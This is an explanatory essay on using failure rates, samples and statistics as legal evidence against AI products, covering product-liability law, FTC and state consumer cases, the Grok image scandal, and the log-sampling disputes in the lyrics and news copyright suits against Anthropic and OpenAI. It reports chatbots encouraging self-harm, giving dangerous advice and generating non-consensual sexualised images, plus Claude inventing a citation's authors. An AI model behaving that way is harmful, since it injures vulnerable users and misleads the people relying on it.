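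In the early 1970s, the US government decided that the wheels on about 200,000 General Motors pickup trucks were defective because some of them had broken. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes the kinds of misuse a maker should expect. The government could prove a defect from the wheels' failure record alone, without explaining why they broke. GM could rebut that proof by showing that the owners' abuse was unforeseeable.

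The court set no percentage for "significant", which depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. A few broken wheels may therefore matter more than many broken radios. The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but it doesn't have to identify anyone injured by a broken wheel.

The comparison with other products can decide the case. In 1988 the same court ruled for GM against the government, which said the company's X-cars were prone to skid when braking. Many owners had reported skids, but heavy publicity had encouraged them to complain, and the evidence didn't show that X-cars braked worse than similar cars. Publicity would similarly inflate the number of complaints about a chatbot in the news.

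American vehicle-safety law already applies to AI in self-driving cars. In December 2025, Waymo said it would recall its robotaxis' software after some had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted about 20 incidents, none of which injured anyone. The recall didn't require a precise failure rate either, because a car that passes a school bus while children are crossing could easily kill one.

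European law on defective products has gone further. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if the products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it is faulty. Boston Scientific's group had warned doctors that some of its pacemakers might lose power early and that a switch in some of its defibrillators might stick. Surgeons replaced the implants, and German health insurers sued for the cost, although nobody had shown that the particular devices removed were faulty.

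The judges reasoned that patients whose lives depend on an implant are entitled to expect one without an abnormal risk of failure. Every implant in the group carried that risk, including those that would have worked perfectly for decades. The court in effect treated the raised risk as the defect. The damage was the surgery needed to remove the implant.

This reasoning applies fairly well to software, since every copy of a chatbot version is the same and an investigator can test the version instead of each copy. But the court stressed how vulnerable heart patients are, and a medical triage system is much more like a pacemaker than a general chatbot is. It would also be harder to show comparable damage, because a user who learns that her chatbot was unreliable can stop using it without an operation.

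A claimant who relies on a group's failure rate also has to show that the rate is actually high. In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish patient argued that his metal hip was defective because early figures suggested that surgeons were replacing that model unusually often. The UK Supreme Court rejected his claim because later analysis of the figures did not reliably show that the hip did worse than the alternatives.

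### What the new European rules presume

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. But a court must presume:

- a defect, if the maker fails to disclose evidence as the court requires, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage;
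- the causal link, if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect;
- either or both, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. None covers the damage itself, which may be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that the claimant didn't use for work. A 4% failure rate might help show that the health chatbot was defective, but a user who wasn't harmed would still have no claim.

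The outcome for the 3,000 injured users depends largely on how the maker may rebut the presumption about causation. Delayed care is the kind of damage that wrong advice about urgent symptoms would cause, but a maker with no logs can answer that two thirds of these people would have delayed anyway. If a court accepts this answer, none of them is compensated, much as under the doubling rule, but if it insists on evidence about the particular user, the maker pays for all 3,000 injuries, as in the version of the *Teamsters* presumption described earlier. The directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, so courts in different countries could reach different results.

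The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the maker still has, so it is of limited help to users whose logs are gone. It is more useful for obtaining the maker's own test results, which may show how often the chatbot failed and when the maker found out.

### Practices likely to injure

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". It must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. A small harm to each of many people can count as substantial injury.

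But "likely" is ambiguous when the risk to each person is small. The original health chatbot's advice gives each user only a 1% chance of injury, yet it is almost certain to injure somebody. In a dispute with LabMD, a laboratory that had exposed patients' records on a file-sharing network, the FTC argued that a low probability could be enough if the potential harm was severe. A federal appeal court doubted this when it suspended the FTC's order in 2016, saying that "likely" couldn't include something with a low likelihood. Two years later it threw out the order for a different reason, that its terms were too vague.

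The chatbot case seems stronger than the LabMD case because a good study of the chatbot could show about 1,000 injuries, whereas nobody knew whether the laboratory's leak would injure even one patient. The statute refers to injury to "consumers", in the plural, so it is natural to consider them together.

The FTC would also need to define the practice carefully, because the definition determines which benefits count. If it objected to offering the chatbot at all, the maker could point to everyone helped by its right answers. If it objected to releasing the chatbot without tests that would have cut the error rate from 4% to 1%, the relevant benefit would be whatever the maker saved by skipping those tests.

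The FTC's case against Rite Aid in December 2023 shows how the agency can use evidence about a whole system. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. In one five-day period, the system issued more than 900 alerts for a single person's image in more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time, so most of the alerts had to be wrong, even if nobody could say which ones or name the customers.

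The FTC had accounts of individual incidents, including one in which staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. But it mainly alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions. The company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it and didn't track how often it was wrong. If a company could defeat such a case by never measuring its errors, it would have a good reason not to measure them, so it makes sense to treat the lack of measurement as part of the wrong.

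Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations but agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years. The order is a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the practice was unfair.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators broader powers based on risk. National authorities can investigate an AI system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, and order its maker to correct or withdraw it. An authority needs evidence about the system and its likely uses, and a failure rate is evidence of that kind. The Act applies in stages:

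| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as manipulation that causes significant harm |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to evaluate those models and fine their makers |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

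The last two dates are later than in the original Act because the EU amended it in 2026. Once the high-risk duties apply, makers will have to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions. An authority that measured lower accuracy than stated would then have evidence of a breach without looking for anyone the system had harmed.

### Claims that a measurement can contradict

American consumer law treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so an advertiser can break the law by using a figure it never checked, even one that might be right.

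Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with the company. He said an investigation had found that its accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it uses such figures in marketing, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

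A rate this low is much easier to disprove than to prove. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a reviewer who checked 300,000 summaries would still have about a 5% chance of finding no severe hallucinations. Pieces would therefore need at least that many summaries, with no severe hallucinations among them, to support its claim with 95% confidence. But if a reviewer found three severe hallucinations in a random sample of 10,000, the company could defend its claim only by disputing the sample or the meaning of "severe", because the chance of finding three or more at the advertised rate is about one in 6,500.

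In April 2025 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, not much better than chance. The FTC said the tool's model was trained on academic writing, while Workado marketed the tool for many kinds of text. The 98% figure might have been defensible for academic writing but badly misleading for other text.

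The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025. It requires the company to have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about its detector's effectiveness. No court ruled on the allegations. The FTC didn't need to identify a student wrongly accused of cheating because of the tool, though there may well have been some.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

A rate is harder to use against a general promise of safety. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists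 the harms the states describe, including reinforced delusions, dangerous medical advice and encouragement to self-harm.

OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it will probably also argue that the people who came to harm were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. That would be an important defence to a claim by one of those people, because it concerns the baseline, but it is much weaker against a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its product. However, the states want damages as well as penalties and court orders, and if the damages are for injuries, the states will have to address the baseline too.

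Florida had sued in June on similar grounds, and its complaint contains many statistics. The 83-page document draws largely on news articles and other public reports (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The state quotes OpenAI's marketing, including Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and then cites studies to argue that ChatGPT is unreliable and dangerous (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). These claims are still allegations, and the studies vary in how much they prove about ChatGPT.

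Florida cites a study by broadcasters in which about 45% of AI answers about the news contained errors. That figure is an average across four assistants, and Google's Gemini did much worse than the others. The relevant figure for a court deciding whether OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT is ChatGPT's own, which was lower but still high at 36%.

The complaint also cites a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, who posed as troubled teenagers. Florida says that chatbots, including ChatGPT, supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month "90% of the time". Clark tested ten chatbots, so the figure means that nine of the ten supported the plan. It does not measure how often any one chatbot would do so if many teenagers asked.

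The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as harmful. Florida's complaint leaves this rate out of its description of the study and instead quotes the group's account of some suicide notes, though the rate seems to be the most useful one for the state's case. The group chose its prompts to probe the safeguards, so the rate doesn't show what happens in ordinary use. Florida could still use it to help contradict a promise that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe, because troubled teenagers need the safeguards most.

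Florida cites evidence about users as well as about chatbots' answers. In one survey, 13% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had received suicidal messages, and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. These are teenagers' own reports about chatbots in general. The state also relies on the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which people using AI did no better than people without it. That result is relevant to whether OpenAI exaggerated how much ChatGPT helps people manage their health, but it can't show that ChatGPT injured patients.

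The main weakness in using these rates is that OpenAI's advertising rarely gives a number for them to contradict. Pieces promised fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000, while "safe" and "helpful" have no agreed failure rate. Florida must persuade a court that reasonable people understood OpenAI to be promising something better than ChatGPT delivered. Florida partly avoids this problem by also arguing that OpenAI's advertisements show people relying on ChatGPT for health care and other serious matters without mentioning that it can be wrong. Proof that ChatGPT makes mistakes fairly often would support that argument even without a promised number.

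Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued in November, also alleging deceptive claims about safety.

Other states rely more on examples than on rates. Kentucky sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, in January 2026. In one of the conversations it quotes, a chatbot told a user worried about their weight to starve for a week or two. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Kentucky says that some of the users were children but doesn't give the ages of those in the examples. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't, but this does little to help the company because the conversations took place in 2025 and it has since added safeguards.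 As in Getty's case, a real example proves that the system could fail in that way, though it doesn't show how often.

### What regulators did about Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January and soon ordered it to stop producing and distributing illegal images.

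The regulators acted mainly on news reports, complaints and the images themselves, many of them public. California also cited an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok had produced around the new year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. That rate was a good reason to investigate, but it was weak proof of a breach because some of the people may have been invented and others may have consented. A campaign group extrapolated from a sample to produce the best-known estimate, that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group published it on 22 January, after all these regulators had acted.

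The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission was examining whether X had done this properly before it introduced Grok's features. Ofcom was also investigating whether X had carried out the risk assessments that British law requires. A platform can breach such a duty whether its chatbot makes three thousand illegal images or three million, although the number affects how serious the breach is.

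A single test may be enough for a court to prohibit future conduct. In March 2026, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making sexualised images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day. Offlimits, the Dutch organisation that sued, had shown shortly before the hearing that Grok could still make such an image. This cast doubt on xAI's assurance that its safeguards worked, and the court did not need to estimate how many users would get round them.

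From 2 December 2026, the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act also bans AI systems designed to make such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. Evidence of how often a system produces the images on request should help in deciding whether its safeguards are reasonable.

Most of the victims in Grok's images were unidentified, but they or their friends could often recognise them. The regulators could proceed without tracing these women, but a woman who found her picture could also bring her own claim, unlike the chatbot users who delayed care.

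### What counts as one violation

Consumer laws in many American states set a maximum penalty for each violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land (2026). According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, Kansas law has the same maximum and may allow a separate penalty for each day a practice continues. The total penalty can depend far more on how violations are counted than on the failure rate.

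Suppose the health chatbot's maker falsely advertises an error rate below 1%. All 100,000 users see the advertisement, and the maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation.

| One violation for each | Number | Maximum penalty | Evidence for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 1 | $5,000 | A copy of it |
| Injury from the advice | 1,000 | $5 million | A comparison with people who didn't use the chatbot |
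| Wrong answer | 4,000 | $20 million | The logs, or a sample of them |
| User who saw the advertisement | 100,000 | $500 million | Account records |

If the wrong is a false statement, the first and last rows fit best, because the maker misled users who got right answers as well as those who got wrong ones. The failure rate then proves that the advertisement was false but doesn't affect the count. Counting wrong answers makes more sense if the law forbids giving dangerous advice.

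New Mexico's first trial against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how loosely a jury may settle the number of violations. Fortune (2026) describes how state investigators posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received. But the state based its penalty request on the number of teenage users rather than on those incidents. According to MLex, it multiplied the $5,000 maximum penalty by two kinds of violation and by 208,700, the average number of teenage users, which gives about $2.1 billion. Quartz reports that the state said this user count came from Meta.

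In March 2026 the jury found 37,500 violations of each kind and applied the maximum penalty to all of them, for a total of $375 million, according to Expert Institute. DW reports that a juror told reporters the jury had compromised on the estimated number of teenagers affected. The jurors had no list of 37,500 victims, and nobody had shown that each of those teenagers had been harmed. Meta said it would appeal. In August a judge added $567 million in relief. The eight states are using the case as their model against OpenAI.

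A second New Mexico trial, over what Meta had told people about privacy and harmful content on Facebook, produced a far larger number of violations. In September the jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*) and had committed 43,899,720 violations (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). That is about 1.7 million violations for each lie, in a state of about 2.1 million people, so the total probably reflects the size of the audience.

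At $5,000 per violation, the maximum would have been about $219 billion. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), or about $570 per violation. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* quotes the judge describing the lies as "systematically broadcast". When there are that many violations, the main decision about punishment is how much to charge for each one. The same would be true in Florida, which says that ChatGPT has millions of users there. One violation for each of one million users would allow a penalty of up to $10 billion.

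Some courts have examined the count more strictly. California accused Johnson & Johnson of misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. A judge counted 275,195 violations and set a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million in total. In 2022, an appeal court cut the total to about $302 million. It upheld the penalties for printed and online marketing but removed those for sales conversations, because the state had no evidence of what the company's staff had said in them.

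If a company has deleted its chatbot's logs, a regulator may know that the chatbot had 100,000 conversations about urgent symptoms but not what it said in any of them. The regulator could estimate a failure rate by re-running typical questions, but a court that followed the California decision strictly might refuse to use that rate to calculate the number of past violations.

Sampling is much easier to defend when the logs survive. If 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations contain wrong answers, the true rate is probably between 2.9% and 5.4%. All 100,000 conversations would then contain roughly 2,900 to 5,400 wrong answers, for a maximum penalty of between $15 million and $27 million. A cautious court could use the lower figure to avoid penalizing the company for violations that may only reflect an unlucky sample.

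American judges have disagreed about such extrapolation in lawsuits accusing companies of billing the government for unnecessary health care. In 2014, a judge in Tennessee let the government use a sample of 400 nursing-home admissions to prove false claims by Life Care Centers across a much larger group of admissions. The company settled before trial. The next year, a judge in South Carolina refused to allow sampling in a case against another nursing-home company, Agape, partly because the patients' records still existed and experts could review them all.

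The South Carolina judge's objection would be weaker for a chatbot if another AI system could grade all 100,000 conversations cheaply and people checked enough of its grades to estimate its errors. De-identified logs would be enough, because the state usually keeps a civil penalty, so the court doesn't need to know whom to pay.

Many European laws avoid the need to count separate offences by tying the maximum fine to a company's size. The maximum is 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act and, for large companies, 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. Regulators still consider how many people a breach affected and how badly, but they can use an estimate for this without treating each person counted in it as a separate offence.

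## How samples of real AI outputs have been drawn and disputed

Lawyers in two large copyright disputes have obtained random samples of what chatbots told their users, and campaigners and journalists have sampled the images that Grok posted on X. The arguments over these samples have mostly been about how many outputs to draw, who wrote the prompts, and how reliably anyone can classify the results.

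### Five million exchanges with Claude

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They allege that it trained its chatbot, Claude, on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced those lyrics on request. In March 2025 the court ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of Claude's exchanges with users, drawn from hundreds of millions of records covering six months. The two sides couldn't agree on the sample's size.

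Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, gave the usual formula. Suppose a share *p* of all the records are requests for lyrics. In a random sample of *n* records, the share will typically miss *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error, and about 95% of samples will land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Call that multiplier *z*. Dividing the margin by *p* gives a relative margin of error, *r*:

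*r* = *z*√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), and therefore *n* = *z*²(1 − *p*)/(*r*²*p*).

Both sides used 95% confidence and a prevalence of 0.00006, or six requests for lyrics in every 100,000 records. The publishers accepted that prevalence only for the sake of argument, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025). They disagreed about the margin of error, *r*. Anthropic thought 25% was good enough, meaning that an estimate of 0.006% would represent a range from 0.0045% to 0.0075%, while the publishers wanted 5%.

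| | Relative margin | Records needed, by the formula | Expected requests for lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1.02 million | 61 |
| The court | 11.3% | 5.01 million | 301 |
| The publishers | 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 |

The publishers asked for 24.5 million records, fewer than the 25.6 million the formula gives. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of records, and the usual correction for a limited supply would reduce 25.6 million to 24.5 million if there were about 570 million records in all. That total fits Chen's "hundreds of millions", so the correction probably explains the difference.

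The last column of the table matters most. When *p* is tiny, 1 − *p* is almost exactly 1, so the relative margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of *np*, the number of hits the sample should contain. Five million records should yield about 300 hits, give or take 34, or 11.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many records. Anthropic was right that the size of the whole collection hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

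Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose a sample of five million in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). At the hearing, the two experts had agreed that any margin of error from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid. The order derives the sample size from a margin of 11.3%, but such an odd figure suggests that the margin was calculated from a round five million. Van Keulen also struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that defended the 25% margin. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the declaration's citations, and Claude had given a real article a false title and false authors. Van Keulen said this error damaged the declaration's credibility and had influenced her decision.

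The prevalence of 0.006% was only a guess, but a wrong guess can't bias the result. If requests for lyrics were ten times as common, the sample would contain about 3,000 of them and the margin would shrink to 3.6%. A more serious limitation is that the figure refers to requests for lyrics, and the publishers need to know about Claude's answers. If Claude supplied protected lyrics in response to one request in ten, the sample would contain about 30 such answers at the guessed prevalence, with a margin of about 36%.

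That partly supports the publishers' argument for a larger sample, which was that the case involved many kinds of prompt, some much rarer than others. Anthropic replied that the publishers had alleged "massive" infringement but were now treating requests for lyrics as if they were as rare as lightning strikes.

### Why half the sample came from 27 days

Anthropic wanted to draw records at random from the full six months. The publishers wanted records from fixed days before and after they sued. Van Keulen ordered random selection but divided the sample at 18 October 2023, the day the publishers sued, with 2.5 million records from the 27 days up to that date and 2.5 million from the 156 days after it.

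The first period therefore supplies half the sample, though it contains only 15% of the days and, if Claude was gaining users, perhaps an even smaller share of the records. Anyone who wants a rate for the whole six months has to weight each period's rate by that period's share of all the records.

Suppose the first period contains 10% of the records, and requests for lyrics make up 0.012% of records before the lawsuit and 0.004% afterwards. The sample would contain about 300 lyrics requests from the first period and 100 from the second. Adding them gives 400 in five million, or 0.008%. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.012% + 0.9 × 0.004%, or 0.0048%, so the raw count overstates the rate by two thirds.

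In this example, the uneven split makes the overall rate slightly less precise, with a margin of about 15% instead of 13%. But it greatly improves the comparison between the periods before and after the lawsuit. A simple random sample of five million would have included only 500,000 records from the earlier period, with about 60 requests for lyrics instead of 300. Comparing the periods matters because the publishers say Anthropic added safeguards against copying only after they sued.

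The weights depend on how many records each period contains. Van Keulen let Anthropic share its detailed counts of user queries with only the lawyers in the case, so an outsider who learned only the number of hits might not be able to calculate the overall rate.

### Prompts written by the publishers

Some of the people asking Claude for lyrics were investigators testing it for the publishers. Chen warned that the days around the filing might contain an unusual amount of this testing, and it could easily distort a count of something so rare. Suppose investigators sent 5,000 requests for lyrics during a period with 50 million records. A sample of 2.5 million would include one record in twenty, and so about 250 of the investigators' requests. If 0.006% of the other records were requests for lyrics, the sample would include only about 150 from everyone else.

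Anthropic also wanted to know how often the investigators had failed, arguing that the publishers' test records proved little if each success had taken hundreds of attempts. The publishers had handed over only the 4,659 records that they relied on, and in May 2025 van Keulen refused to make them disclose the rest. Prompts that lawyers write for a case can reveal how they think about it, and American courts generally protect such material.

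In October 2025 she ordered a limited disclosure, because the publishers planned to use their investigators' success in getting lyrics as evidence that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work. She thought it only fair for Anthropic to learn how often the safeguards had worked. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers had to disclose how many of their own exchanges were in the five-million sample, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the safeguards or otherwise failed.

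The parties then argued about a second set of about 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching six months of data for the titles and words of the publishers' songs. Such a search is good for finding copying, but it can't measure how common copying is, because it leaves out nearly all the conversations without any. The publishers said that the set was not a sample "in any sense". They still planned to use records in it that came from other users, and Anthropic wanted the same three numbers for it.

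Van Keulen agreed with Anthropic but barred its lawyers from asking witnesses about the numbers in depositions, according to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits. In the post's hypothetical example, the investigators needed 1,000 prompts to get one infringing lyric, which might suggest that the safeguards work for the average user. That would be some evidence, but investigators may try strange prompts that ordinary users wouldn't, and most of those may fail. Their success rate could be higher or lower than the rate for people who simply ask for a song's lyrics.

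The three numbers didn't satisfy Anthropic, which was still asking for the prompts and answers themselves in December 2025, according to Law360's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*. The publishers had also wanted more than the sample, but in August 2025 a judge denied them the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics.

### What the sample has added so far

In 2026 both sides asked District Judge Eumi Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. So far the sample seems to have mattered less than the long fight over it would suggest. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers base their claim about Claude's answers mainly on their own investigation, which they say produced exact or near-exact copies of the lyrics to all 499 songs in the case. They argue that copying a work for the owner's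 investigator is still infringement.

If the court accepts that argument, the publishers don't need to show how often Claude copied their songs to prove that it did. They are the injured party no matter who typed the request, like Getty with its watermark.

Anthropic replies that the person who prompts Claude is the infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed answers. Anthropic also says that the publishers dropped their claims over infringement by other people the night before it filed its brief, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks such cases. Those claims would have depended more on what ordinary users did, so dropping them probably made the sample less important.

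The rate at which Claude gave real users the lyrics could still matter to Anthropic's main defence, *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, so a very low rate would help Anthropic. But PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) says the company's reply brief relies on an expert who calls Claude's *current* safeguards "extremely effective". The sample can't test that claim because it ends in March 2024. Neither of these summaries gives any rate from the five million records.

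Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She seemed open to the idea that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute. She had not ruled by the end of October.

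Her complaint also bears on the sample. Exact copies of a song, garbled versions and new songs in the same style could appear at very different rates, and nobody can count infringing answers until the parties or the court decide which of these to include.

### OpenAI's chat logs

In the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, the samples are larger. News publishers, including The New York Times, first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations that seemed to involve the publishers' work, saying that more than 99.99% of the logs were unrelated to the case.

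Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations in November 2025, after removing details that could identify users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, reasoning that even conversations without any copied articles could be relevant to fair use. If OpenAI's percentage was right, fewer than 2,000 of the conversations were relevant to the case, but the others help show what people mostly use ChatGPT for. A keyword search would also have missed copying in conversations that didn't contain the search terms.

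The two companies' samples also use different units. Anthropic's records are single exchanges, each with one prompt and one answer, while OpenAI's are whole conversations. A conversation with ten exchanges has ten chances to contain a copied passage, so a rate per conversation is not comparable to a rate per exchange. Exchanges in the same conversation also tend to be alike. If 300 copied answers came from 100 conversations, three from each, the margin of error would be about 20%, rather than the 11% for 300 independent ones.

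In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These add very little to estimates of common uses of ChatGPT, which the first 20 million conversations already measure almost exactly, but they could make estimates of rare uses much more precise. If one conversation in a million contained a long copied passage, the first sample would include about 20 such conversations, giving a margin of error of 44%. The full 108 million would include about 108, reducing the margin to 19%, provided that both sets came from the same pool of conversations.

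A publisher is also more likely to find copies of a particular article in a larger sample of logs. Suppose ChatGPT copied an article in 1,000 conversations out of ten billion. A random sample of 20 million conversations would include two of those 1,000 on average, but would have about a 14% chance of including none.

Adding more logs doesn't make a sample representative if the missing logs differ from the ones that were kept. ChatGPT's users can delete their chats, and in 2025 Wang worried that people who had used it to get around newspapers' paywalls might delete theirs once they heard about the lawsuit. That May, she ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. The parties could then compare a sample of deleted chats with a sample of chats that users had kept to test whether the two differ.

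Leaving out deleted chats skews the overall rate more when users delete more chats and when the rate of copying in those chats differs more from the rate in kept ones. Suppose users delete 10% of their chats, and copied passages appear in 100 of every million kept chats and 300 of every million deleted ones. The true rate is then 120 per million (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300), so an estimate based only on kept chats would be a sixth too low. If users delete half their chats, the true rate is 200 per million, and the estimate would be half that.

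Paired samples also have to be large. With a million chats in each and a rate of 100 per million among the kept ones, the deleted chats would need a rate of about 130 per million before anyone could be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't due to chance. A finding of no difference would apply most directly to recent chats, because the 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and OpenAI had already erased most of what users deleted in those years. Extending the finding to that period requires assuming that people deleted chats for much the same reasons before the lawsuit became famous as they did afterwards.

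### Three million images from Grok

The estimate of three million sexualised images came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days. The group classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. California cited a different analysis of 20,000 images.

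| | In the sample | Share | Estimate for 4.6 million images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised | 12,995 | 65% | 3.0 million | 2.96 to 3.02 million |
| Sexualised, apparently of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,000 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The first estimate is precise to within about 1%, and the second only to within about 20% because it depends on 101 hits. Both intervals are sound, but limited. Even the lower figure for children is appalling. A sample of 20,000 is easily large enough to measure a feature that appears in most of the images.

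But the intervals account only for chance variation in which images were sampled. They don't account for mistakes in classifying the images, which the group did with the help of AI software, or for disagreement about what counts as "sexualised", which the group defined to include people in underwear or swimwear. The intervals also don't show how many of the images depict real people who hadn't consented.

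The number of victims is also uncertain, because three million images could show 100,000 women 30 times each or three million women once each. A researcher could narrow the range by checking how often the same face appears in the sample, though a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million would miss most of the repeats. Images that people made privately with Grok's own app were not in the sampling frame, so they would add to the total.

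In a separate estimate, The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images over nine days and judged that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two estimates differ by 1.2 million, about twenty times the width of the Center's interval, but they don't contradict each other. The Center also counted images of men and children, covered two more days and tried to estimate the total, whereas the newspaper was deliberately cautious. A court setting a penalty for each image would first need to choose a definition, and that choice would affect the total far more than the sample size would.

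### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A person or program grading a sample can miss real failures or flag acceptable outputs. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reviews all 100,000 conversations with the original health chatbot, which gives wrong advice in 4% of them.

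| | Total | Flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Right answers | 96,000 | 2,880 |
| All answers | 100,000 | 6,480 |

The failure rate appears to be 6.5%, but 44% of the flagged answers are fine. The grader wrongly flags only 3% of right answers, but these make up a large share of the flags because there are 24 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

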